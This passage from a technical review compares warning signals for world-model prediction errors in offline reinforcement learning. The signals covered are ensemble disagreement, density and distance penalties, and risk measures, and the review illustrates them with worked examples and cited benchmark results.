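| 1 | 0.8400000 | 0.8399998 | 0.0000002 |
| 5 | 0.087945 | 0.087951 | 0.000006 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0435 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.185 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 22 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.57 |

The gap between the two predictions roughly doubles at each step on average, although it sometimes shrinks for a step or two. By step 22, the predictions are unrelated.

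A penalty on one-step disagreement misses this. It compares the models' predictions from the same state, so it adds up to at most 0.0000055 over 22 steps. MOReL's test for unknown steps also compares one-step predictions, so it wouldn't stop the rollout at any reasonable threshold. To detect the problem, the planner has to let each model run its own rollout from the start and compare where the rollouts end up.

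Density doesn't detect the error at any horizon. With r = 4, a long log covers the whole range from 0 to 1. Coverage is thinnest at 0.5, where the density is still about 64% of that of evenly spread data. Both rollouts stay within this range, so every predicted state is well covered by the log, including the ones that are completely wrong.

In principle, this uncertainty is epistemic, because more data could make the estimate of r more precise. But if the error in r shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, each extra step of reliable prediction takes about four times as much data, and ten extra steps take about a million times as much. Measuring the real state every few steps and planning again is usually more practical. Even then, the measurement has to be precise, since an error of 0.001 in the starting state grows to the size of the whole range in only about ten steps.

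Comparing whole rollouts can also make a planner too cautious. A reward that depends only on the average of x over a long run is easy to predict, because with r = 4 that average is 0.5 from almost every starting point. But a penalty on how far apart the rollouts end would be large, even though the models disagree only about details that don't affect the reward.

### Contact between objects

Contact can produce the same sensitivity in a single step. Suppose the block goes 10 centimetres left if the robot's finger touches the corner to the left of a certain point, and 10 centimetres right otherwise. A smooth network can't represent a jump, so it might learn a steep slope centred on that point, with the prediction changing from 10 centimetres left to 10 centimetres right over one millimetre of finger position. If the finger lands a tenth of a millimetre to the right of the point, the network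 predicts that the block will go 2 centimetres right, an error of 8 centimetres.

The models' disagreement depends on how far differences in training shift their slopes. A shift of about 0.05 millimetres makes the predictions differ by about 1 centimetre. A shift of 0.2 millimetres makes them differ by about 4 centimetres, similar to the scatter in the predictions for the corner nudge. Disagreement therefore gives a warning near the critical point, but it can be much smaller than the error. A familiarity penalty gives no warning if the log has plenty of nudges there.

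A less precise camera can lower the disagreement penalty while making the outcome harder to predict. If the robot's camera locates the finger only to the nearest few millimetres, the models cannot predict the block's direction from their inputs, but with enough data their disagreement still disappears.

Pathak and colleagues give the example of a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys' movements aren't inherently random, but each key's position is extremely hard to predict, so an agent that seeks prediction error could play with the keys forever. An agent that seeks disagreement will move on if its models settle on the same rough average. That is good for a curious agent, but a cautious planner would take the same agreement as a sign that the keys are safe to plan with.

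### Penalizing bad outcomes directly

Since neither penalty reliably measures the risk from random outcomes, a designer can penalize that risk directly. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) does this with 1R2R, a method that treats randomness and lack of knowledge as one kind of risk. One of its risk measures is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at a level of 10% is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes.

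At each step of an imagined rollout, 1R2R draws several possible next states from an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance. It estimates the future reward from each state and continues from one of the worst, so the agent trains mostly on unlucky outcomes. If the models disagree, or agree that the outcome varies widely, the worst draws are much worse than the average and the agent learns to avoid the action.

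In a simple case, the penalty has an exact form. Let σ_A be the standard deviation of the random outcomes, and σ_E the standard deviation of the models' mean predictions. If both are normally distributed and the future reward changes by K for each unit of change in the next state, then

CVaR at 10% = average value − 1.755 × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

The penalty is multiplied by K, so noise that doesn't affect reward adds no penalty. For example, a noisy television makes the next image unpredictable, but K is zero if no reward depends on the image. A penalty on the predicted variance of the state would instead make the agent avoid the room with the television.

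Combining the two uncertainties, however, makes the agent much less sensitive to model disagreement where outcomes are noisy. With K = 1 and no noise, a disagreement of 1 adds about 1.76 to the penalty. If the noise already has a standard deviation of 3, the same disagreement adds only about 0.28.

Rigter and colleagues tested 1R2R on two tasks with random outcomes. In one, the agent had to exchange a sum of money before a deadline while the exchange rate moved at random. In the other, it chose doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varied at each step. The table shows averages over the worst tenth of runs and over all runs. CODAC is an earlier risk-averse method without a world model, and TD3+BC keeps the agent close to recorded actions.

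| Method | Currency, worst tenth | Currency, all runs | HIV, worst tenth | HIV, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| TD3+BC | 27.0 | 100.4 | 35.8 | 70.5 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0 | 0 |

On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the average result in the worst tenth of runs but lowered the overall average by about a fifth. Replacing the ensemble with a single model made little difference, so most of the protection came from accounting for predicted randomness, not model disagreement. TD3+BC had the best overall average but one of the worst results in bad runs, which shows that staying near recorded actions doesn't by itself protect an agent from bad luck. MOPO also penalizes predicted variance, but it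 failed completely on the HIV task.

Staying near the data did better when the recorded behaviour was skilled. In another test, random forces pushed a simulated hopper and walker, which could fall over. On four datasets that recorded a robot's whole training up to a moderate level of skill, 1R2R averaged 42.9 over the worst tenth of runs, compared with 29.6 for TD3+BC. On four that mixed moderate and expert behaviour, TD3+BC averaged 58.5 and 1R2R 36.6. An agent that copies a skilled collector probably also copies the behaviour that keeps the robot upright.

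IQL, one of the two strongest methods in Jackson and colleagues' comparison, scored between −1.2 and 7.3 on the four datasets of whole training runs. Rigter and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on deterministic benchmarks. They chose each method's settings by testing policies in the real simulator, so the results show how these methods perform under favourable conditions.

### Risk over a whole plan

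Applying a risk measure at every step can make an agent far too cautious, because it plans for an unlikely run of bad outcomes. A single step has a 10% chance of landing in the worst tenth of its outcomes, but if the steps are independent, the chance that ten in a row do is one in ten billion. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead applies CVaR to the total return, so good steps can offset bad ones.

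Measuring risk over the whole plan also distinguishes noise from ignorance. Suppose random gusts push a drone about 1 centimetre off course at each step, in either direction. The gusts partly cancel, so after 100 steps the drone is typically about 10 centimetres off. If the drone instead carries a load of unknown mass that pulls it 1 centimetre lower than predicted at each step, it ends up 100 centimetres too low. A penalty on each step's standard deviation might treat the two cases the same.

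*Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) uses a drone with an uncertain load as an example of errors correlated over time, and limits the risk of breaking a safety constraint over the entire plan. 1R2R draws again from the whole ensemble at every step, so an error that should persist through a rollout can partly cancel out, as the effects of random gusts do.

### Separate weights for noise and ignorance

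Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, give the two uncertainties separate weights. Their planner, RAZER, minimizes roughly

expected cost + w_A × predicted noise − w_E × disagreement

where both uncertainties are standard deviations added up over the steps of the plan. The minus sign makes disagreement a bonus, because this agent can still collect data and should visit places where its model needs improvement. An agent with a fixed log would need a plus sign. A further term adds a large cost if the predicted chance of entering a forbidden area exceeds a limit, whichever uncertainty causes it.

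One test of RAZER used a maze where an agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The middle bridge was the shortest, but random gusts could blow the agent off it. The upper bridge was the longest, but its walls made it the safest. The model had enough data from all parts of the maze, so neither a familiarity penalty nor a disagreement penalty would have done much to rule out the middle bridge. Without RAZER's noise penalty, the planner sometimes tried that bridge and reached the goal in only 58% of 50 runs. With the penalty, success rose to as much as 96%. When the penalty was too large, the agent barely moved.

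The noise penalty also changed how a simulated robot arm carried a box across a table. The gripper's hold varied at random over part of the table, so the arm could drop the box when lifting it there. With the penalty, the arm slid the box through that part and lifted it only where the grip was steady. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise. Vlastelica and colleagues had replaced the learned models with copies of the simulator, including its noise, so there was nothing left to learn about the dynamics. The arm still needed the penalty to avoid dropping the box.

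## How closely each signal matches actual prediction error

In a simulator, engineers can check a warning signal directly. After an agent practises inside the learned model, they copy each imagined state and action into the simulator and record what happens next. They can then compare the penalty at each step with the model's actual error there.

Rank correlation is the usual measure of how closely a signal matches prediction error. It is 1 if the signal puts the steps in the same order as their errors, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. If the signal and the error are jointly normal with a rank correlation of 0.8, then in a randomly chosen pair of steps, the one with the larger error has the higher signal about 80% of the time. This falls to 71% at a correlation of 0.6 and 50% at 0.

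A signal can have a fairly high rank correlation with prediction error and still be no help to a planner choosing among familiar plans. Suppose half of the steps are familiar and have small errors, and the other half are unfamiliar and have large ones. A signal that separates the two halves perfectly but is random within each half has a rank correlation of about 0.75.

### Density models and foreign images

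Density models of images can rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones, even though density seems the most direct measure of familiarity. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images. It concluded that likelihood alone can't identify the training set or inputs like it, and that the models seemed to capture low-level statistics instead of what the pictures show.

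An image can have a far higher density than a typical training image and still be unlike almost anything in the training data. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), each drawn independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Halving every number in a typical image raises the natural logarithm of its density by about 1,152. The log density of images drawn from this distribution has a standard deviation of only about 39, so the faded image is far outside their usual range.

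Distance has the same problem here. The faded image is closer to a typical training image (squared distance about 3,840) than two typical training images are to each other (about 6,144).

This is a failure to detect foreign images, but a planner needs to detect prediction errors, which is a slightly different task. A world model might predict faded images well, and the experiment with house numbers didn't test whether predictions about them would be wrong.

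*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) lists several of the many corrections researchers have tried, including likelihood ratios, adjustments for image complexity, and tests of whether an input's likelihood is typical. A typicality test would catch the faded image because its likelihood is much too high.

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) proposes another correction and cites work on why the paradox rarely appears in tabular data. The paradox may therefore matter less for robots whose states are short lists of positions and speeds than for robots that plan with images.

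### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the density model were perfect. Density measures how much data there is per unit of space, so stretching the space lowers it and squeezing the space raises it. If f is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

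density at f(x) = density at x ÷ |slope of f at x|

Suppose a log contains pushes whose speeds are spread evenly between 0 and 10 centimetres per second. The designer could record the speed, its square or its square root. All three contain the same information, but they give different penalties when the penalty is the negative natural log of the density.

| Recorded quantity | Penalty for a push at speed 1 | Penalty for a push at speed 10 |
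|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Square of speed | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Square root of speed | 1.6 | 0.5 |

A planner would avoid fast pushes if the designer recorded the square of the speed, slow pushes if the designer recorded its square root, and neither if the designer recorded the speed itself.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that the designer could produce almost any ranking this way. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density equal to that score everywhere, and it only has to stretch or squeeze one coordinate. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. Training a network to produce codes with a standard normal distribution therefore doesn't determine which inputs will get high densities.

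One illustration is a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all of them close to black, with about one in a thousand white. A person would notice the white pixels, but a density test would not single them out, because the black pixels are spread over a region of colour space about a thousand times larger, which gives both groups the same density. The test would flag a particular dark grey instead. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) works through a similar case, in which a change of variables leaves the ordinary data with no low-density region, so searching for anomalies in such regions finds nothing.

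Distance from the training data depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. If a designer records position in millimetres instead of metres, the same change in position adds a thousand times as much distance. This matters for planners that use compressed codes, because training determines the coordinates of those codes. Model disagreement depends on the units of the predicted state, but changing the input coordinates doesn't affect it as long as the models still make the same predictions.

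One remedy is to divide the density by a second density, because a change of coordinates scales both by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. But the designer must choose the second density, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed.

### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

A more accurate density model can be worse at detecting foreign data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which ordinary data come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose you draw one number from each and guess that the one with the lower density under a model of the ordinary data is foreign. You will be right about 86% of the time if you use the true density, and 92% of the time if you use a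 wrong density centred far below zero. The wrong density does better because it falls steadily as the numbers rise, and the foreign number is usually the higher one.

The same pattern appeared in features that a neural network had computed from photographs. Making the density model of these features less accurate steadily improved its detection of images from outside the training distribution.

They mainly criticize using image classifiers to detect foreign inputs. They trained one network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped so much that a distance measure separated dogs from the training classes barely better than chance. In larger networks, measuring distance along only the most useful directions improved detection a lot, but directions that helped with one foreign dataset made detection worse on others. Distances between a world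 model's codes could have the same weakness, since a designer can't know in advance which differences will matter.

They also criticize measures of epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles, for getting worse at detecting foreign inputs as the training set grows. With unlimited data, an ensemble's models would agree everywhere, including on foreign inputs.

This is a fault for a planner only if all the models have learned the same wrong rule, as when the straight lines missed the bump. Detection tests can't show whether the rule is wrong, so experiments that compare each signal with the model's actual errors are more useful.

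### Ensemble penalties and true errors

Lu and colleagues compared several penalties with actual prediction error, using the half-cheetah and hopper robots from D4RL. In one test, they trained models on one dataset and measured their errors on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. In a harder test, they trained policies inside the models without any penalty and chose the five that exploited the model most, judged by how far their real returns fell short of the predicted ones. They then replayed those policies' imagined steps in the simulator. The table gives rank correlations between each penalty and the squared error of the predicted next state.

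| Penalty | Half-cheetah, other data | Hopper, other data | Half-cheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| MOReL's largest gap between two models | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one model from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

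The ensemble standard deviation had the highest rank correlations with actual prediction error. This version combines the spread of the models' average predictions with the noise each model predicts, so its small lead isn't evidence for disagreement alone. MOReL's penalty, the purest measure of disagreement here, did nearly as well.

The last two penalties also use the whole ensemble, but they were nearly useless on the half-cheetah. Both depend heavily on the exact shape of each model's predicted distribution. Using an ensemble therefore doesn't guarantee a good warning signal, because much depends on how the designer turns its predictions into a single number.

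The scores on the half-cheetah also fell from about 0.8 to about 0.6 when the policies were exploiting the model. The penalty is meant to catch this exploitation, and Lu and colleagues say that doing so requires better penalties.

Prediction errors didn't always grow as a rollout moved away from the data. They often came in spikes, after which the rollout could return to valid states. The models also predicted some states far from the data accurately, and the ensemble's uncertainty about those states could be low.

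Lu and colleagues marked the 10% of steps with the largest prediction errors and, separately, the 10% furthest from any recorded example. They then tested how well the penalty, the ensemble standard deviation, picked out each group. A random marked step had a higher penalty than a random unmarked step about 90% of the time for large errors and 79% of the time for large distances. The penalty therefore tracks the model's errors more closely than it tracks distance from the data.

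It works less well as an alarm for the 1% of steps with the largest errors. The corresponding figure for those steps was 93%, but the average precision was only 0.25, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if the planner has many other plans to choose from, but the false alarms could rule out a lot of good ones.

### Nearest neighbours and the predicted outcome

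These results don't show how well distance itself would predict errors. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SUMO*, compared the two, and their distance measure did better than the ensemble penalties they tested. For each imagined step, it joins the state, the action and the predicted next state into one list of numbers, and finds the nearest such list in the log. The penalty is

u = log( distance to the nearest recorded transition + 1 )

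To test SUMO, which measures distance from the training data, researchers trained a policy without a penalty on each of 15 D4RL datasets, used it to generate 10,000 imagined steps, and replayed them in the simulator. SUMO had the highest rank correlation with the model's true prediction error on 11 of the 15 datasets. On six of the datasets, the researchers also tried leaving the predicted next state out of the distance calculation. The table shows average rank correlations.

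| Signal | All 15 datasets | The six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, including the predicted next state | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Distance, state and action only | not tested | 0.63 |
| MOReL's largest gap between two models | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MOPO's predicted variance | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Distance based only on the state and action, the usual familiarity signal, had a lower rank correlation with prediction error than disagreement did on five of the six datasets. SUMO's advantage therefore depends on including the model's prediction.

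Suppose the log contains a push after which the block slid 4 centimetres, but the model predicts a slide of 9 centimetres for exactly the same push. The distance between the states and actions is zero, but the full distance, which includes the prediction, is 5 centimetres, the same as the model's error. SUMO can detect this error even if every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, in which case the familiarity signal and the disagreement penalty would both be zero.

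In terms of densities, the negative log of the joint density splits into two parts:

−log p(s, a, s′) = −log p(s, a) − log p(s′ | s, a)

SUMO's distance roughly combines two measures, how unfamiliar the state and action are and how surprising the predicted outcome is given the logged data. It penalizes even accurate predictions when no recorded transition is nearby.

Qiao and colleagues didn't test the ensemble standard deviation, which had done best in the study by Lu and colleagues, so SUMO's lead might shrink in a fuller comparison. SUMO also raised the average scores of four existing methods, including MOPO from 59.7 to 69.3 and MOReL from 70.7 to 75.1. But the agents still used an ensemble to predict what would happen next, so SUMO replaced the ensemble only as a warning signal.

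### One model instead of an ensemble

*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) replaces the ensemble with a single model that predicts the next state one number at a time, using the earlier predictions to make each new one. This helps when the numbers depend on each other, as an angle's sine and cosine do. The penalty is the standard deviation the model predicts.

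The title can be misleading in a comparison of density and disagreement, because "density" here means p(s′ | s, a), the density of the next state given the current state and action, rather than how common the state and action are in the training data. A network can predict a sharply peaked distribution for a state it has never seen, so the method doesn't measure how familiar a state is.

The single model was better calibrated than the ensemble, meaning its predicted spread matched its actual errors more closely. If a model is perfectly calibrated, the true outcome falls below its predicted 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. On a medium-skill hopper dataset, the largest gap from this ideal was 5.6 percentage points for the single model and 23.3 for the ensemble. The single model also had the smaller gap on the other three hopper datasets.

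The ensemble overestimated its errors. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member already predicted about the right amount of spread, and that adding the disagreement between members made the total too large. But they measured calibration on held-out steps from the same log, so a planner could still find places where the single model predicts little spread but makes large errors.

Neither model was consistently more accurate over ten steps. The single model explained 50% of the variation in the true states on data from a random policy, compared with 94% for the ensemble, but on data recorded during the robot's training it explained 96% and the ensemble 70%. Agents trained with the single model scored 64 to 71 on the three datasets with more skilled behaviour, while those trained with the ensemble scored 14 to 32. On the random data, both sets of agents scored about the same. All these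 results come from one simulated robot, and the agents' scores come from only three runs each and vary widely.

A signal can rank states well by prediction error and still be poorly calibrated. If a designer halves every penalty, the rank correlation with error stays the same, but the planner will take more risks. *UNIQ*, which measures disagreement between estimates of future reward, corrects the scale by dividing the disagreement by a typical large error on held-out data. This division can't correct the ranking, because the divisor is the same in every state.

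### Noise that grows with distance

Koprulu, Djeumou and Topcu (2025), in *Neural Stochastic Differential Equations for Uncertainty-Aware, Offline RL*, built distance from the data into the model's own predictions. Their method, NUNO, describes motion over a short time roughly as

change in state = f(s,a) × time + [ σ(s,a) + h(η(s,a)) ] × random noise

Here f is the average motion, σ is the randomness the model learned from the data, and η is a learned measure of distance from the data. The function h turns that distance into extra noise, which grows with η up to a fixed limit. Imagined rollouts therefore scatter more as they move away from the data.

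In a simple version, a network learns the average distance from any point to the recorded data points. Koprulu and colleagues prove that this average is at least the distance to the centre of the data, and that moving in the direction that reduces it fastest leads towards the data's convex hull.

But, as in the DOGE example, the average distance can be the same between two clusters as at the clusters, so penalizing it can miss the gap between them. The full version trains η to be close to zero and flat at each recorded point and to curve upward around it, so each cluster can have its own low point, with higher values in between.

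NUNO subtracts a multiple of η from the reward and ends a rollout when the total η gets too large. Because η measures only distance from the data, a penalty based on it is a familiarity penalty, although Koprulu and colleagues call η an estimate of uncertainty.

In recorded states, η was highest for random actions and lowest for recorded ones, and its value for the policy's actions fell towards the recorded level during training. This confirms that η measures unfamiliarity, as it was trained to do, but not how closely it matches prediction error.

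On the walker, NUNO's model made much smaller errors than an ensemble over long rollouts, with some help from built-in equations that defined velocity as the rate at which position changes. NUNO also averaged 83.8 on 12 D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 49.4 for MOPO. But a better world model can raise returns even if its warning signal is no better. The main version of NUNO also used the true reward function instead of a learned one. With learned rewards, it averaged 82.4.

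### Combining disagreement with distance

If disagreement and distance miss different errors, combining them might work better than either alone. Li, Lu and colleagues tried this with image classifiers by adding a distance score to an uncertainty score. The combined score improved detection for some classifiers on one foreign dataset but had no clear advantage on two others.

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested whether model disagreement tracks prediction error in world models of a simulated cheetah. The first group was five PreJEPA predictors that shared an image encoder but began training from different random weights. Vakalis ran the same five-step action sequences in the models and in the simulator, and compared the predictors' disagreement with the error in their predicted image features.

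Disagreement tracked prediction error much more closely when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, which kept the models near their training data, than when the actions were random. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 with the trained policy and 0.027 with random actions, where the 95% interval of −0.029 to 0.080 included zero. If the scores are normally distributed, disagreement would put about 75% of pairs in the right order with the trained policy and about 51% with random actions. In a follow-up, Vakalis varied the starting states and the actions separately, and disagreement became less informative as either moved away from the training data.

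This is a serious problem for the view that disagreement gives a reliable warning in unfamiliar situations. It doesn't mean that the models agreed there, because disagreement could have been high for nearly all the random actions without indicating which predictions were worst.

Vakalis then added a support score, which measures how far the model's features are from the training data. The combined score averaged the percentile rank of the disagreement with the support score. Across all the PreJEPA tests, adding the support score raised the rank correlation by 0.024, with a 95% interval of 0.009 to 0.040.

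To test whether the rule worked on other types of model, Vakalis applied it unchanged to three TD-MPC2 models and then to three newly trained LeWorldModel models. The table shows the rank correlations with prediction error after five steps.

| Signal | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Equal mix | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Support distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

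The mix did slightly worse than disagreement in both cases, and the 95% intervals for the differences excluded zero. For TD-MPC2, the difference was equivalent to putting about 78% of pairs in the right order instead of 79%. The mix was worse in each of the three LeWorldModel runs, so one bad run doesn't explain the result. Support distance alone was much weaker than disagreement.

Weighting the two scores equally may be part of the problem. If both scores had about the same spread, the correlations in the table imply that giving support distance about a quarter of the weight would have raised the rank correlation to about 0.80 for TD-MPC2 and 0.44 for LeWorldModel. This is a rough calculation made after seeing the results, and nobody has tested those weights on new models. Instead of adding the two scores, a designer could use distance to decide when to trust disagreement, which would fit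 the PreJEPA results better.

Vakalis recommends using disagreement as the default and rechecking any support score before applying it to a new type of model. The transfer tests covered only one task, one design for collecting test cases and one fixed rule, so they don't show that every such correction would fail. They also didn't measure whether ranking errors more accurately leads to better plans.

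Support distance can also make a wrong prediction look safe, because a planner measures it from the predicted state. In the PreJEPA models, the predicted states moved towards the training data while moving away from the states that the cheetah actually reached.

The choice of error measure also matters. In another experiment, Vakalis tested whether three LeWorldModel models could predict how different actions would change the cheetah's speed five steps later. A simple readout could recover the current speed from the models' codes, but their predictions of the actions' effects were worse than predicting no effect.

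The overall predicted change in the code pointed in nearly the right direction, but the part that represented speed was almost unrelated to the true change and about 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An error averaged over all the features could therefore look acceptable even though the model is wrong about which action makes the cheetah run faster. The five PreJEPA models didn't fail as badly, but they predicted almost none of the actions' effect on speed. Disagreement's rank correlation of 0.678 was with the error in all their features, so it doesn't show that disagreement would reveal mistakes about speed.

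## Long imagined rollouts and changed physics

A familiarity signal can miss a mistake if the world model wrongly predicts a state close to the training data. Ensemble disagreement can fail in the same way over a long rollout, decreasing even as the imagined states move further from what would really happen.

Suppose the training data lie around position 0, and the real robot is stuck at position 8. In the data, robots that strayed from 0 soon returned, so each model in the ensemble predicts that the distance to 0 shrinks to about half at each step. The exact fraction varies slightly between models, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

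| Step | Predicted position | Error | Distance to data | Disagreement about next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 |

Over ten steps, a penalty equal to the distance from the data adds up to about 16 for the mistaken rollout and 80 for an accurate one, in which the robot stays at 8. The mistaken rollout therefore gets the smaller penalty. Running a separate rollout with each model exposes chaotic error growth, but it doesn't help here because every rollout ends up near 0. After five steps, models with fractions of 0.45 and 0.55 are only about 0.25 apart, and both are wrong by more than 7.5.

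### Drift in Dreamer-style models

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the kind of world model used by Dreamer, a family of agents trained on imagined rollouts. The model compresses camera images into a code that includes a memory of earlier steps. While the robot is acting, each new image corrects the code. During an imagined rollout there are no images, so the model predicts each code from the previous code and the action. Another network predicts the reward from the code.

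Berger and colleagues trained these models on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah run, a one-legged robot hop and a two-legged robot run. They did five training runs per task, each with a different random seed. Five extra networks predicted the next code, and their disagreement served as the uncertainty estimate. To measure physical error, the researchers trained a decoder to recover the robot's body position from the code, then ran the imagined actions in the simulator and compared the results. The rollouts lasted 50 steps and started from either familiar states, where disagreement was lowest, or unfamiliar states, where it was highest.

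Physical error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states. In the others, it started high but quickly fell to about the same level, while the error kept growing. The model also predicted more reward than the actions earned, but its reward predictions were accurate when real images corrected the code at every step.

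As an explanation, Berger and colleagues propose that well-supported regions attract the rollouts. In two-dimensional plots of the codes, a rollout from an unfamiliar state joined the paths that rollouts usually take. When an ensemble instead predicted a similar cheetah's positions and speeds directly, its predictions were unstable and disagreement was high. The regions that attract rollouts also seem to be those where the robot performs well, which would explain the inflated rewards. Berger and colleagues describe the plots as observations, not definitive findings.

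Disagreement may have fallen partly because the unfamiliar states were chosen for having the highest disagreement. Extreme values tend to be followed by less extreme ones, even if nothing attracts the rollout. But this can't explain the rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement stayed flat while the error grew.

### Why a density check can miss the drift

If the imagined codes end up where training data are plentiful, they will also pass a density check. Berger and colleagues used their plots and low disagreement to judge how well supported a region was, so their experiment doesn't test this directly. Vakalis's distance measurements in the PreJEPA models are more direct evidence of this drift.

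*MEND* (Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) tested a density check on two navigation tasks. It used DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features a fixed, pretrained network computes from each camera image. For the density check, it fitted a normal distribution to the features of real states. It labelled the half of the predictions with larger errors as wrong. Given a random pair of one wrong and one correct prediction, the density check picked out the wrong one about 65% of the time on one task and 63% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that had learned which states can follow the current one picked out the wrong prediction 80% and 69% of the time.

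The fitted distribution was very simple, so a better density model might catch more errors. But no check on the predicted state alone can catch an error if the wrongly predicted state is itself ordinary. For example, if the robot turns left and the model predicts that it turned right, the predicted view of the right-hand corridor may look exactly like a real one.

The mistake can also occur before the rollout starts. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) describe a maze whose layout is missing from the training data. The model may reconstruct the agent and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of a different, familiar maze. A familiarity signal computed from the code would then measure how familiar the wrong maze is.

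Hansen and Wang are more optimistic about warning signals, because they think such errors occur mostly where data are thin. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. The first signal turns a predicted code into an image, re-encodes it and measures how much the code has changed. The second measures how much the prediction varies when the model generates the same next frame from different random noise. The third measures how much the prediction shifts while the model is generating it. Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the rollout's error.

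These correlations are high, but the sequences came from many tasks, so a signal could score well just by separating tasks the model had learned well from those it had learned badly. A planner has to compare plans within one task. It also searches for plans with high predicted reward, and the model's predictions may have larger errors on those plans than on recorded sequences.

### Short rollouts and the edge of reach

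An obvious response to drift is to keep rollouts short. Many offline methods do this, but it can cause a failure of its own, even with a perfect world model. A method that trains a policy on short rollouts needs an estimate of the reward that would follow the last step. It usually trains a network, Q, to provide this estimate, using the update

Q(s,a) ← r + γ Q(s′,a′)

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state, s′. The update corrects the estimate at s by relying on the estimate at s′. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some states only ever appear as s′.

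Suppose the log covers positions 0 to 10, the robot moves at most one position per step, and each rollout starts at a logged position and lasts five steps. Positions beyond 10 give no reward, but the network happens to estimate a value of 20 at position 15. The robot can reach position 15 only on the last step, so no update starts from there and training never corrects the estimate. With γ = 0.99, the estimate for moving right from position 14 becomes 19.8, and for moving right from position 10 about 19. The policy therefore moves the robot toward position 15. Raising the estimate at 14 may also raise the one at 15, because the same network produces both, and the estimates can then grow without limit.

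Sims and colleagues reproduced this failure in a small test where an agent moved in two dimensions and trained on rollouts from the true dynamics. They fixed it by correcting the estimates only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states sampled during training.

They then tested MOBILE, which penalizes model disagreement, on nine D4RL datasets, using either its learned world model or the true simulator. The penalty was zero in the simulator because a perfect model produces no disagreement. They also tested their own method, RAVL, which trains several Q networks and uses the lowest of their estimates. These estimates tend to differ at states that training never updates, so the lowest one is conservative there. The table gives average scores over three datasets per robot.

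| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

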